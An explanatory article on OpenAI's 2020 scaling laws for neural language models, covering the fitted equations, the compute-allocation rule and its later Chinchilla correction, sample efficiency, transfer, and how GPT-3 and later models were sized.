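# How OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws for language models were read

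## What did OpenAI report in January 2020?

A neural scaling law is an equation, fitted to experimental results, that predicts a neural network's error from the network's size, the amount of data it trains on, or the amount of computation used to train it. In January 2020, a team at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) found that a model's error fell along a smooth curve as each of the three quantities grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Engineers later used the curves to decide how large a model to build, while forecasters and AI safety researchers used them to argue about how capable such models would become, and how soon.

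Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) trace precedents for the idea back to 2001 in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling papers. That year, Michele Banko and Eric Brill found a similar curve for programs that choose between easily confused words. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues found such curves in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. The OpenAI team worked with larger models and also supplied equations for trading one quantity against another. Those equations changed how people spent money.

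### Tokens, loss and compute

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 2020 study used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and words in its training text averaged about 1.4 tokens each. The model's parameters are adjustable numbers that determine the probabilities. Training starts with random parameter values. Each step compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

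To score a model, researchers take text that it did not train on, look up the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, and take the negative logarithm. The average of these numbers is the loss. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write it as

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T} \log \hat{p}(x_{n+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\right]$$

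where $T$ is the length of the context, $\hat{p}$ is the model's probability and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many passages. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would have a loss of zero. One that spread its bets evenly over the 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 2.3 nats means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in ten (a geometric mean, strictly).

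No model can bring the loss on real text to zero, because some words can't be reliably predicted from the words before them. Nobody can reliably complete "my sister's name is", for example, however much text they have read. The loss that even a perfect model would have is called the irreducible loss, or the entropy of the text. In the October 2020 follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues call the rest the reducible loss and interpret it as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. They could not yet give a meaningful estimate of the irreducible loss for written language, even with data from the largest models of the day.

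Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Running a network forward over one token costs about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens processed, the total is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Kaplan and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days, or PF-days. One PF-day is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which is how many a machine performs in a day at $10^{15}$ operations a second.

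### How to read a power law

The curves are power laws, which means that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. The formula is $L = (x_c/x)^{\alpha}$, where $x$ is the quantity that grows, $x_c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the exponent. Taking logarithms gives $\log L = \alpha \log x_c - \alpha \log x$, a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. This is why papers use log-log axes, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, such as ten. Each step to the right then requires ten times as much additional input as the one before, which is easy to miss when the curve looks like a straight line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the exponents for language models are small, so multiplying compute by a huge factor may reduce the loss only modestly.

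If text has an entropy above zero, the total loss cannot fall below that floor and must eventually level off. Only the reducible part, the loss above the floor, can keep following a straight line. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, but they saw no bend in their data and fitted the total loss without a floor, which gives smaller exponents. For example, if the floor were 2 nats and a larger model brought the loss down from 4 to 3, the total would fall by a quarter while the reducible part would halve, and an exponent fitted to the reducible part would be about 2.4 times as large. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, report that leaving out the floor can understate exponents more than twofold in practice. The 2020 exponents describe total loss over the range that the team measured, so they are not comparable with later exponents fitted only to the reducible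 part.

### The experiments

The models were Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models since 2018. A Transformer can draw directly on every earlier token in the context when it makes each prediction. The training text, WebText2, came from web pages whose links on Reddit had earned at least three "karma" points, a crude filter for pages somebody found worthwhile. It contained 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, and the team set aside 660 million of those tokens for testing.

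The team varied one thing at a time where it could. Model size ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the amount of text from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. Most runs used a context of 1,024 tokens and lasted 250,000 parameter updates, each on a batch of 524,288 tokens. That is 131 billion tokens per run, or nearly six passes through the full dataset. Training the largest model for that long takes roughly 14 PF-days of compute.

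Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings, the parameters that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens, out of their parameter count because the trend looked cleaner without them. This choice became important later. By their count, a network with $n$ layers of width $d$ has about $12nd^2$ parameters. The omission makes little difference for the largest models. One with 48 layers of width 1,600 has about 1.5 billion parameters by this count, and its vocabulary matrix would add only 80 million. In small models, though, the omission can exclude most of the parameters. One with two layers of width 128 counts as 393,000 parameters and has another 6.4 million in its vocabulary matrix.

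OpenAI ran two side experiments to test how general the pattern was. It scored its models on books, Wikipedia and other web text, and their losses on these fell in step with their loss on WebText2, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. It also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. These matched the Transformers on tokens near the start of a context but did worse on later ones.

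### The fitted equations

Each of the three basic laws applies when one quantity limits performance and the other two are plentiful. The last two columns below are calculated from the exponents.

| Bottleneck | Fitted law (loss in nats) | Doubling multiplies the loss by | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, with ample data and training to convergence | $L = (8.8 \times 10^{13}/N)^{0.076}$ | 0.95 | about 9,000-fold |
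| Data, with a large model | $L = (5.4 \times 10^{13}/D)^{0.095}$ | 0.94 | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute, spent in the best way | $L = (3.1 \times 10^{8}\ \text{PF-days}/C)^{0.050}$ | 0.97 | about 1,000,000-fold |

Kaplan and colleagues work through the first row. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95. For their largest model, the law gives a loss of about 2.30 nats, and for a model twice as large, about 2.18. That gain of 0.12 nats is several times the variation of about 0.02 that the team saw when it repeated a run with different random starting values. The large constants in the formulas mark the point at which each formula would give a loss of exactly one nat. They change with the vocabulary and have no deep meaning.

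The team obtained the data law by training a single network of 36 layers and width 1,280 on smaller and smaller subsets of the text, stopping each run when the test loss no longer fell. For the compute law, the team picked the best model size for each budget, then estimated how much compute the run would have used with much smaller batches, since large batches save time but waste some computation. Without this adjustment, the figures at a fixed batch size give an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.050. The team recommended the adjusted law for extrapolation.

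A fourth equation covers the case in which parameters and data are both limited:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

The equation reduces to the parameter law when data is unlimited, because the second term vanishes, and to the data law when the model is unlimited, because the first term does. Otherwise, the larger term dominates. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on only 2.3 billion tokens of text, the predicted loss is 2.59 nats, using the team's fitted values for this equation ($\alpha_N = 0.076$, $\alpha_D = 0.103$, $N_c = 6.4 \times 10^{13}$, $D_c = 1.8 \times 10^{13}$). Making the model ten times larger lowers the predicted loss by about 2 percent, to 2.53. With unlimited data, the same enlargement would lower it by 16 percent.

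The equation also gives a rule for avoiding overfitting, which is when a model learns chance patterns in its training text that do not carry over to new text. The penalty depends on the ratio $N^{0.74}/D$, so a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to keep the penalty the same. The equation fit the results well except on the smallest dataset. The researchers chose its form partly as a matter of taste, and they acknowledged that one of the three principles behind it had weak support.

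Most later work replaced this equation with a simpler one from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which adds separate terms for model size and data to an explicit floor. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) shows that this simple sum is inaccurate when a model is very large or very small for its data. Its proposed equation keeps the floor and separate exponents of the 2022 version but restores the outer exponent of the 2020 version. This reduced the average error in predicting the largest runs from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent on the team's own set of training runs, but only from 2.5 percent to 2.3 percent on another group's larger set. The 2020 team therefore seems to have been right that model size and data interact, although its particular constants have not lasted.

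### How to divide a compute budget

Since compute is roughly $6ND$, a fixed budget forces a choice between a large model that processes little text and a small one that processes a lot. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the split with the lowest loss. They compared runs directly, and they also derived the answer from an equation for loss as a function of model size and training steps. The two methods agreed closely:

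$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about five times larger, trained on about twice the data. Over a billionfold increase in compute, the model would grow nearly four-million-fold and the data only 270-fold. By the team's fitted constants, the best model for one PF-day of compute has about 1.3 billion parameters and is trained on 20 billion tokens, or 15 tokens per parameter. For 1,000 PF-days, it has about 200 billion parameters and is trained on 130 billion tokens, or less than one token per parameter.

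The rule depends on the finding that larger models reach a given loss with less data. It also implies that training should stop early, when the loss is about 10 percent above the level where it would converge. The usual practice was to train to within about 2 percent of that level. By the paper's equations, a model 2.7 times larger that stopped early would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute.

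Readers often confuse the allocation rule with the overfitting rule. The overfitting rule, $D \propto N^{0.74}$, gives the amount of data $D$ needed to keep a fully trained model of size $N$ from overfitting. Under the allocation rule, data grows only as $N^{0.37}$. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the overfitting rule does not in general describe efficient training, but the survey by Li and colleagues quotes $N^{0.74}$ as the 2020 finding on how to allocate compute.

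The paper's allocation rule turned out to be wrong. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reported, after training more than 400 models, that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, each roughly as $C^{0.5}$. They attributed much of the error to the 2020 paper's fixed-length runs. During training, a schedule gradually shrinks the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and the last stretch of that schedule lowers the loss noticeably. The 2020 schedule was set for the full 131 billion tokens, so a loss measured partway through came from a model whose learning rate was still high. That loss was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended at that point. Training on less data therefore seemed less effective than it was, which affected the estimate of how model size and data should grow.

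Other researchers put more weight on how parameters were counted. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the discrepancy mainly to leaving embedding parameters out of the count, combined with the small size of the 2020 models. (Chinchilla is the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their rule.) Barkeshli and colleagues support this explanation, since they could reproduce the discrepancy in two-layer Transformers by counting parameters with or without the embeddings. Nobody has settled how much each cause contributed, but the direction of the correction is not in doubt.

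### What the authors made of it, and what they doubted

Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to keep improving, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They also compared their equations with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas regardless of what its individual molecules are doing. They suggested that one could similarly predict a model's loss from a few bulk quantities and ignore most details of its construction, including its depth and width, which hardly mattered in their tests.

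The comparison was generous to the new laws, because physicists can derive the ideal gas law from the motion of molecules and so know when it will fail. The OpenAI team had no such derivation. It hoped that somebody would find the "statistical mechanics" beneath its "thermodynamics", and its list of caveats begins with the lack of a solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws. Without one, the team wrote, it was hard to determine "in what circumstances they can be trusted". The team had also noticed that two of its laws contradict each other when extended far enough.

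The remaining caveats are more technical. The fits were poor for the smallest datasets, and the team had not tried to improve them with regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting). The compute estimate left out computation that grows with the length of the context. A setting the team had not tuned might have affected the trends. The team also had not tried higher learning rates for runs that stopped before convergence. In hindsight, that last caveat deserved more attention than it got, because the allocation rule recommends such runs and Hoffmann and colleagues later found fault with the paper's handling of the learning rate.

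Six years later, the theoretical gap has narrowed but not closed. Cagnetta and colleagues write that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model trained on real text. Their formula for the data law uses two measurable properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much each extra token of context helps to predict the next one. The formula matched small models that they trained on two datasets. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponents come from general features of the training method and the Transformer, and that the text affects only the constants. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small Transformers on random walks through a random network of points and found that the loss followed a power law even though the data contained none, which suggests that power laws in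 the loss need not come from power laws in language. These accounts can't all be complete. Until researchers choose between them, the laws remain, as in 2020, good summaries of the range in which researchers have tested them.

People outside the engineering teams, including some who worked on AI safety and forecasting, knew the paper's results early. Its acknowledgements list eleven people who contributed discussions and feedback on drafts. Two of them were Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), and Ajeya Cotra, who later in 2020 circulated a long forecast of when transformative AI might arrive.

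### Timeline

- January 23, 2020: OpenAI publishes the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues.
- May 28, 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters trained on about 300 billion tokens, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).
- October 2020: Henighan and colleagues, many of them authors of the January paper, extend the laws to images, video and mathematics. For language they fit the GPT-3 results with a compute exponent of 0.048, close to the 0.050 of January.
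- March 2022: Hoffmann and colleagues correct the allocation rule. Ten times the compute should go into about three times the parameters and three times the data.

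## In what sense are larger models more sample-efficient?

One model is more sample-efficient than another if it reaches the same loss after training on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models are more sample-efficient than smaller ones, and they predicted that future models would be "much more sample efficient than has been previously appreciated." Readers often confused this finding with two other claims. The first is that, with a fixed compute budget, it is best to train a large model and stop early. The second is that large models will come to learn language from as little text as people do, which is far less than any language model needs. The paper argues for stopping early, but it never compares models with people.

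### Fewer tokens to the same loss

The OpenAI team trained models of roughly a thousand to a billion parameters and recorded how much training each needed to reach various test losses. A very large model needed almost 100 times fewer tokens than the smallest model that could reach the same loss.

The choice of baseline makes that figure look more impressive than it is. The smallest model that can reach a given loss gets there only as it converges, when each further gain takes an enormous amount of training. Models of more ordinary sizes differ less. The team's equation for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after $S$ updates shows by how much:

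$$L = (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N} + (S_c/S)^{\alpha_S}$$

The fitted values are $\alpha_N = 0.077$, $\alpha_S = 0.76$, $N_c = 6.5 \times 10^{13}$ and $S_c = 2{,}100$. The first term is the loss the model would converge to with unlimited data. The second is the remaining gap to that loss, which shrinks as training proceeds. The second term does not depend on $N$, so the gap shrinks at the same rate for models of every size. A larger model therefore reaches a given loss in fewer steps only because its converged loss is lower.

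The table below, calculated from this equation, compares three models on the way to a loss of 2.86 nats.

| Parameters | Loss at convergence (nats) | Updates needed to reach 2.86 nats | Compute, relative to the smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.80 | 93,000 | 100% |
| 270 million | 2.60 | 12,000 | 35% |
| 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 4,300 | 69% |

The number of tokens needed falls in the same proportion as the number of updates, because the best batch size, according to the team's measurements, depends on the loss and not on the size of the model. The largest of the three models is therefore the most sample-efficient. It still needs about twice as much compute as the middle one, since each update uses more. Its figure of 4,300 updates is also the least reliable, because the equation fits poorly early in training. The largest model is the better choice when text is limited, but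 the middle one is preferable if compute is the main constraint.

### Why stop 10 percent above convergence?

In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues work out the cheapest model for any budget. They start from the learning-curve equation above and replace the number of updates with the compute that pays for them. Compute is $C = 6NBS$, where $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch, so $S = C/(6NB)$ and

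$$L = (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N} + (6BS_cN/C)^{\alpha_S}.$$

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" sets $B$ to the critical batch size, which is roughly the point beyond which larger batches begin to waste a lot of computation. The critical batch size approximately doubles for every 13 percent decrease in the loss.

Now hold $C$ fixed and make the model 1 percent larger. The first term falls by about 0.077 percent, because a larger model converges to a lower loss. The second rises by about 0.76 percent, because the same budget now pays for fewer updates. The loss is lowest when the two changes cancel, which happens when

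$$\alpha_N\,(N_c/N)^{\alpha_N} = \alpha_S\,(6BS_cN/C)^{\alpha_S}.$$

The batch size depends on the loss, but at the minimum a small change in $N$ leaves the loss unchanged, so this dependence drops out. The second term must therefore be $\alpha_N/\alpha_S$ times the first, or about 10 percent of it. The first term is the converged loss, so the best use of any compute budget is to stop training when the loss is about 10 percent above the converged loss.

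The appendix then compares this with the usual habit of training to within 2 percent of convergence. If both models are to reach the same loss, the ratios of model size and of updates are

$$\frac{N_{10\%}}{N_{2\%}} = \left(\frac{1.10}{1.02}\right)^{1/0.077} \approx 2.7, \qquad \frac{S_{10\%}}{S_{2\%}} = \left(\frac{1+1/0.10}{1+1/0.02}\right)^{1/0.76} \approx 0.13.$$

The larger model therefore makes 7.7 times fewer updates. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.35, hence the paper's 65 percent saving in compute. The first two rows of the table are an example of this comparison.

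A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. At the upper end of that range, it needs 45 percent fewer updates, so a laboratory with enough machines to run in parallel could use the extra compute to finish sooner. At the lower end, the finished model takes less compute to run.

The 10 percent figure is less certain than the algebra makes it look. The team fitted the learning-curve equation to losses measured partway through training, which Hoffmann and colleagues later blamed for the faulty allocation rule. The equation also lacks a constant term for the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. With that term included, the same algebra fixes only the ratio between the two reducible terms. As models grew, the constant would make up more of the total loss, so the distance from convergence would be a shrinking percentage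 of it. The 2022 correction called for smaller models and more text, but it kept the practice of stopping before convergence.

### An independent test

Li, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley reached a similar conclusion at almost the same time in *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020). They trained Transformers of many sizes either to fill in hidden words or to translate from English to French. The first task used models of 3 to 24 layers and about 3.4 billion words from books and Wikipedia articles, and the second used 36 million sentence pairs. They measured elapsed time as well as updates, because a large model might need fewer updates and still take longer if each one is slow. To keep the comparison fair, they timed every model on the same graphics processor and gave each one the largest batch that would fit in memory.

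Larger models needed fewer updates to reach a given error, and in most cases they also needed less time. In translation, however, the largest model improved more slowly per hour than the second-largest, even though it improved more with each update.

The group also checked whether stopping early left large models with a hidden weakness. It stopped word-filling models of different sizes when they reached about the same error, then trained them further on two language-understanding tests. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 12-layer model scored 84.3 percent and the 24-layer model 85.2 percent, even though the larger model had trained for less time. Large models were also more robust to compression, in which engineers delete the smallest parameters or store parameters less precisely. After equal training time, a large model compressed heavily usually beat a small one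 compressed lightly to the same size in memory. This mattered because the usual objection to training a large model is that it costs more to run afterwards.

In the most telling experiment for sample efficiency, the group reduced the amount of training text. With a random 5 percent of the text, the 24-layer model trained no faster than the 12-layer one. With 1 percent, or about 34 million words, the largest models did worse than smaller ones because they overfitted, though the 12-layer model still beat the 3-layer one. A larger model therefore gets more out of each token when tokens are plentiful, but not necessarily when the collection is small and fixed. A comparison with people depends on how well a model learns from a small, fixed collection.

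### Pre-training in place of task data

Training first on something else can also reduce the amount of data a model needs for a task. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much this helps. The work came from OpenAI, and three of its four authors had also worked on the January paper, so it was not an independent test of the 2020 results.

The team trained models to predict Python code in three ways. Some saw only Python. Others first trained on 24 billion characters of English text, a stage called pre-training, and then on Python, a stage called fine-tuning. A third group pre-trained on an equal mix of English and code in other programming languages. For each fine-tuned model, the team asked how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. It called this quantity the effective data transferred,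 $D_T$, and found that

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

where $D_F$ is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of parameters. For pre-training on English, $k = 1.9 \times 10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$. In one case, a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. Pre-training was worth roughly 1,000 times that amount of additional Python. (The fitted equation gives about half as much.)

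Because $\beta$ is about twice $\alpha$, making a model ten times larger has about the same effect as using 100 times more fine-tuning data. Either change multiplies the effective data transferred by only about 2.4. More importantly, on a small set of Python files, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while pre-trained models continued to improve. A larger model can thus make better use of scarce task data, provided that it has been pre-trained on a lot of other data.

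English web pages contain some Python, which could have produced the effect on its own. To check, the team added Python amounting to 0.3 percent of the English text. If the text already contained that much Python and this explained the whole effect, the addition should have doubled the effective data. Instead, the effective data grew by a factor of 4.5, which suggests that most of the original benefit came from English.

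The law holds only when task data is scarce, which the team defined as no more than a tenth of the amount needed to come within 1 percent of the best loss. When Python data was abundant, small pre-trained models ended up worse than small models trained from scratch, and adding more data did not let them catch up. The team called this "ossification" and said better tuning might fix it. They had tested the law only on Python, using settings chosen for English.

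Hernandez and colleagues also offered a speculative explanation of GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. By their equation, a model of GPT-3's size trained only on English and then on a single character of Python predicts Python as well as one trained from scratch on 370 million characters of it. With 300 characters of Python instead of one, that figure is 2.8 times as large. The calculation extrapolates the equation by a factor of 100 in model size and 100,000 in data, and it treats examples in a prompt as if they were training data.

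*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) revisits the question with a model of 2.8 billion parameters and a different equation:

$$L = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

Here $p$ is the amount of pre-training data, $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data and $E$ the entropy of the target text. The constant $G$, the "transfer gap", remains even with unlimited pre-training. When $G$ is large, more pre-training soon stops helping and only more task data will lower the loss. The study leaves open whether some other equation would fit better.

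### Do large models learn as economically as people?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern took the most ambitious view in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), arguing that neural networks become "more Bayesian" as they grow and train on harder problems. A Bayesian reasoner starts with expectations and revises them by the rules of probability, so it wastes none of the information it sees. Gwern suggested that a network trained on many different tasks acquires good expectations about tasks in general, becomes "dramatically more sample-efficient", and so needs only a few examples of a new task. The evidence was GPT-3's success with a few examples in its prompt. This is a real form of sample efficiency, but it appears only after the model has trained on 300 billion tokens, and the 2020 scaling laws describe how efficiently models learn during training rather than how few examples they need afterwards.

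In 2021, AI forecasters and safety researchers argued online about how the amount of text a language model is trained on compares with what a person reads. Someone who reads 500 tokens a minute for ten hours a week reads about 300 million tokens in 20 years. GPT-3 was trained on a thousand times as much and was still worse than an educated adult at many tasks involving text. But it could repeat facts that had probably appeared only a handful of times in its training data, and it could pick up a new text task from a short prompt. One proposed explanation was that GPT-3 was very inefficient at acquiring its general ability but quite efficient at adding to it.

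Others objected that the count left out most of what people learn from. The eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, or about $4 \times 10^{15}$ bits in the waking hours of 20 years. GPT-3's training text, at about 16 bits a token, comes to about $5 \times 10^{12}$ bits, so by this measure a 20-year-old has had nearly a thousand times more data. The reply was that anyone who counts a person's sight must also count what the person learns from it, such as walking, handling objects and recognising faces, none of which GPT-3 can do. The person is more sample-efficient whether the comparison covers text alone or everything.

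The reply is persuasive about GPT-3 but does not settle what a much larger network could do. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If a synapse is comparable to a parameter, which is far from certain, the brain is several hundred times larger than GPT-3. People may learn from less data because their networks are larger. Nobody had tested this by training a network of that size on a human lifetime of experience.

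There are two good reasons to doubt that size explains most of the gap. First, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a later essay by Gwern, points out that people who cannot see or hear often have normal general reasoning, which would be surprising if human learning depended on a flood of sensory data. Second, the essay suggests that children learn efficiently partly because they choose what to look at and what to ask, whereas a language model takes whatever text comes next. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can need far fewer of them.

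The other reason is in the scaling laws. In the 2022 equation of Hoffmann and colleagues, the parameter term falls as $N^{-0.34}$ and the data term as $D^{-0.28}$. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the parameter term is $0.28/0.34$, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss, which would reduce the text needed by a factor of $1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about 8.5. Even an infinitely large model would therefore leave most of a thousandfold gap in place. This holds only for the training methods behind the equation, which assumed a steady supply of new text.

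### Training on little text with plenty of compute

Researchers now have a practical reason to study the opposite case. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the compute spent on pre-training grows fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by 3 percent. They asked how best to train on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited compute, which is somewhat less text than the 300 million tokens a person is estimated to read.

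The usual remedies, repeating the text and enlarging the model, both eventually failed. Even with the learning rate and the number of repetitions tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. This agrees with the overfitting that the Berkeley group saw on 1 percent of its text.

The cure was much stronger weight decay, a form of regularization that pulls every parameter towards zero during training and so makes it harder to memorise the text. The standard setting is 0.1. The best setting for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. With this change, larger models did better at every size tested, and the loss followed

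$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same modest regularization throughout, so their caveat about it was justified. Whether a larger model gets more from a fixed body of text depends on how one trains it.

The equation also shows how soon size stops helping. A model with 300 million parameters has a predicted loss of 3.60 nats, and one with 1.4 billion has 3.47, within 0.04 of the limit for an infinitely large model. To lower the loss further, Kim and colleagues trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions (ensembling). An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated loss for an ensemble with unlimited members, using settings chosen for ensembling, was 3.27.

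At this scale, averaging a few separately trained networks added a good deal to what one very large network can do, which suggests that Gwern's account of why large networks generalise is incomplete. Gwern proposed in a 2020 essay that a large network already works as an ensemble of many smaller ones whose errors average out. If that fully explained generalisation, averaging separate networks should add little. A single network therefore seems to leave some of the information in its training text unused, though models trained on trillions of tokens may behave differently.

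When the team used more and larger models in the ensemble, it estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result, even with unlimited compute. The final model can be much smaller and still keep most of the benefit. A single model of 300 million parameters, trained to imitate an ensemble of eight, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. In a separate experiment, the team continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of this text did better than the standard method using all 73 billion.

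## How did the results change the way models were trained in 2020 and 2021?

Language models were already growing quickly before January 2020, so the scaling laws did not start the trend toward larger models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, traces the record size from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020. Afterwards, developers changed how much text they used for training. They trained models at least ten times larger than the previous record on less text than the leading models of 2019 had used.

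### How OpenAI used the analysis for GPT-3

The GPT-3 team cited "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" as its reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". It compared a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with RoBERTa-Large, a 355-million-parameter model from Facebook released in 2019. Both took about 50 petaflop/s-days of compute to train, but the GPT-3 model was more than seven times larger and processed only 300 billion tokens, while RoBERTa-Large processed 2 trillion, counting repeats. The full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, processed 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with 91 for T5-11B, Google's largest model of 2019, which processed 1 trillion tokens in total.

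OpenAI had more text than it used to train GPT-3. It had collected about 500 billion tokens, and the training run used less than half of the largest source, a filtered copy of web pages. The run went through Wikipedia more than three times, because the team preferred repeating good text to using more ordinary web pages.

OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, on 300 billion tokens each. Using the same amount of text for every model let the team test whether loss and task performance changed smoothly with size, but it made the smaller models a poor use of compute, with the smallest processing 2,400 tokens per parameter. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forecaster's essay on the benchmark results, calls 300 billion tokens "inefficiently much data" for these models, so it plots their scores against loss instead of size. For the same reason, only the largest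 model is evidence of how OpenAI applied the allocation rule.

### What the 2020 rule would have given

GPT-3 took 3,640 PF-days of compute. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted the best model size and amount of text as

$$N = 1.3 \times 10^9 \, C^{0.73}, \qquad D = 2 \times 10^{10} \, C^{0.27}$$

with $C$ in PF-days. Putting in 3,640 gives about 520 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens.

That model would not have fitted the compute budget, however. By $6ND$, training it would take about 6,600 PF-days, nearly twice the compute OpenAI used. This is because $C$ in these fits is the adjusted compute, which assumes very small batches. At the critical batch size, which the paper recommends in practice, a run takes twice as much compute. If GPT-3 had trained at that batch size, its 3,640 PF-days would count as 1,820 in the formulas, which would then give about 310 billion parameters and 150 billion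 tokens. That roughly fits the budget. GPT-3's actual batches were probably smaller than critical, so the right answer lies somewhere between the two estimates.

GPT-3 was smaller than the rule called for and was trained on more text. Kaplan and colleagues had remarked that hardware constraints usually lead researchers to make this choice, and OpenAI did have to split GPT-3 across many processors because it would not fit in the memory of one. According to the 2020 paper's formula for models of the wrong size, using 175 billion parameters instead of 310 billion raises the compute needed to reach the same loss by only about 23 percent. Both the rule and this estimate extrapolate a long way, since the largest model used to fit the formulas had 1.5 billion parameters.

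### The models that came next

The table compares GPT-3 with three large models that followed it and with DeepMind's Chinchilla. The parameter and token counts come from Hoffmann and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from each model's approximate compute, $6ND$. The calculations assume training at the critical batch size for the 2020 rule and 20 tokens per parameter for the 2022 rule.

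| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best size by the 2020 rule | Best size by the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 310 billion | 51 billion |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 320 billion | 52 billion |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 440 billion | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and NVIDIA) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 650 billion | 85 billion |
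| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 490 billion | 70 billion |

The first four models are all somewhat smaller than the sizes given by the 2020 rule, and three to six times larger than those given by the 2022 rule. This is consistent with developers having followed the 2020 paper, but doesn't prove that they did.

The evidence for direct influence is strongest for GPT-3, because its developers said the 2020 scaling laws influenced it. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) lists Jurassic-1 among the later models whose size the 2020 law influenced. Competition with GPT-3 is an equally natural explanation for Jurassic-1's size, since it has 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3 and was trained on the same number of tokens.

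*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports results for a family of six models. The smallest had 44 million parameters and the largest, Gopher, had 280 billion. The GPT-3 study had a similar design. Researchers studying the effects of scale have a reason to include one very large model, whether or not it is the best use of the compute.

The influence of hardware and prestige is most visible in Megatron-Turing NLG. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) presents it as the largest model of its kind and begins with the infrastructure and the methods for dividing one model among many processors. NVIDIA sells the processors, and both NVIDIA and Microsoft had written software for this purpose. A record-breaking model demonstrated their products well, even if a smaller one would have predicted text better.

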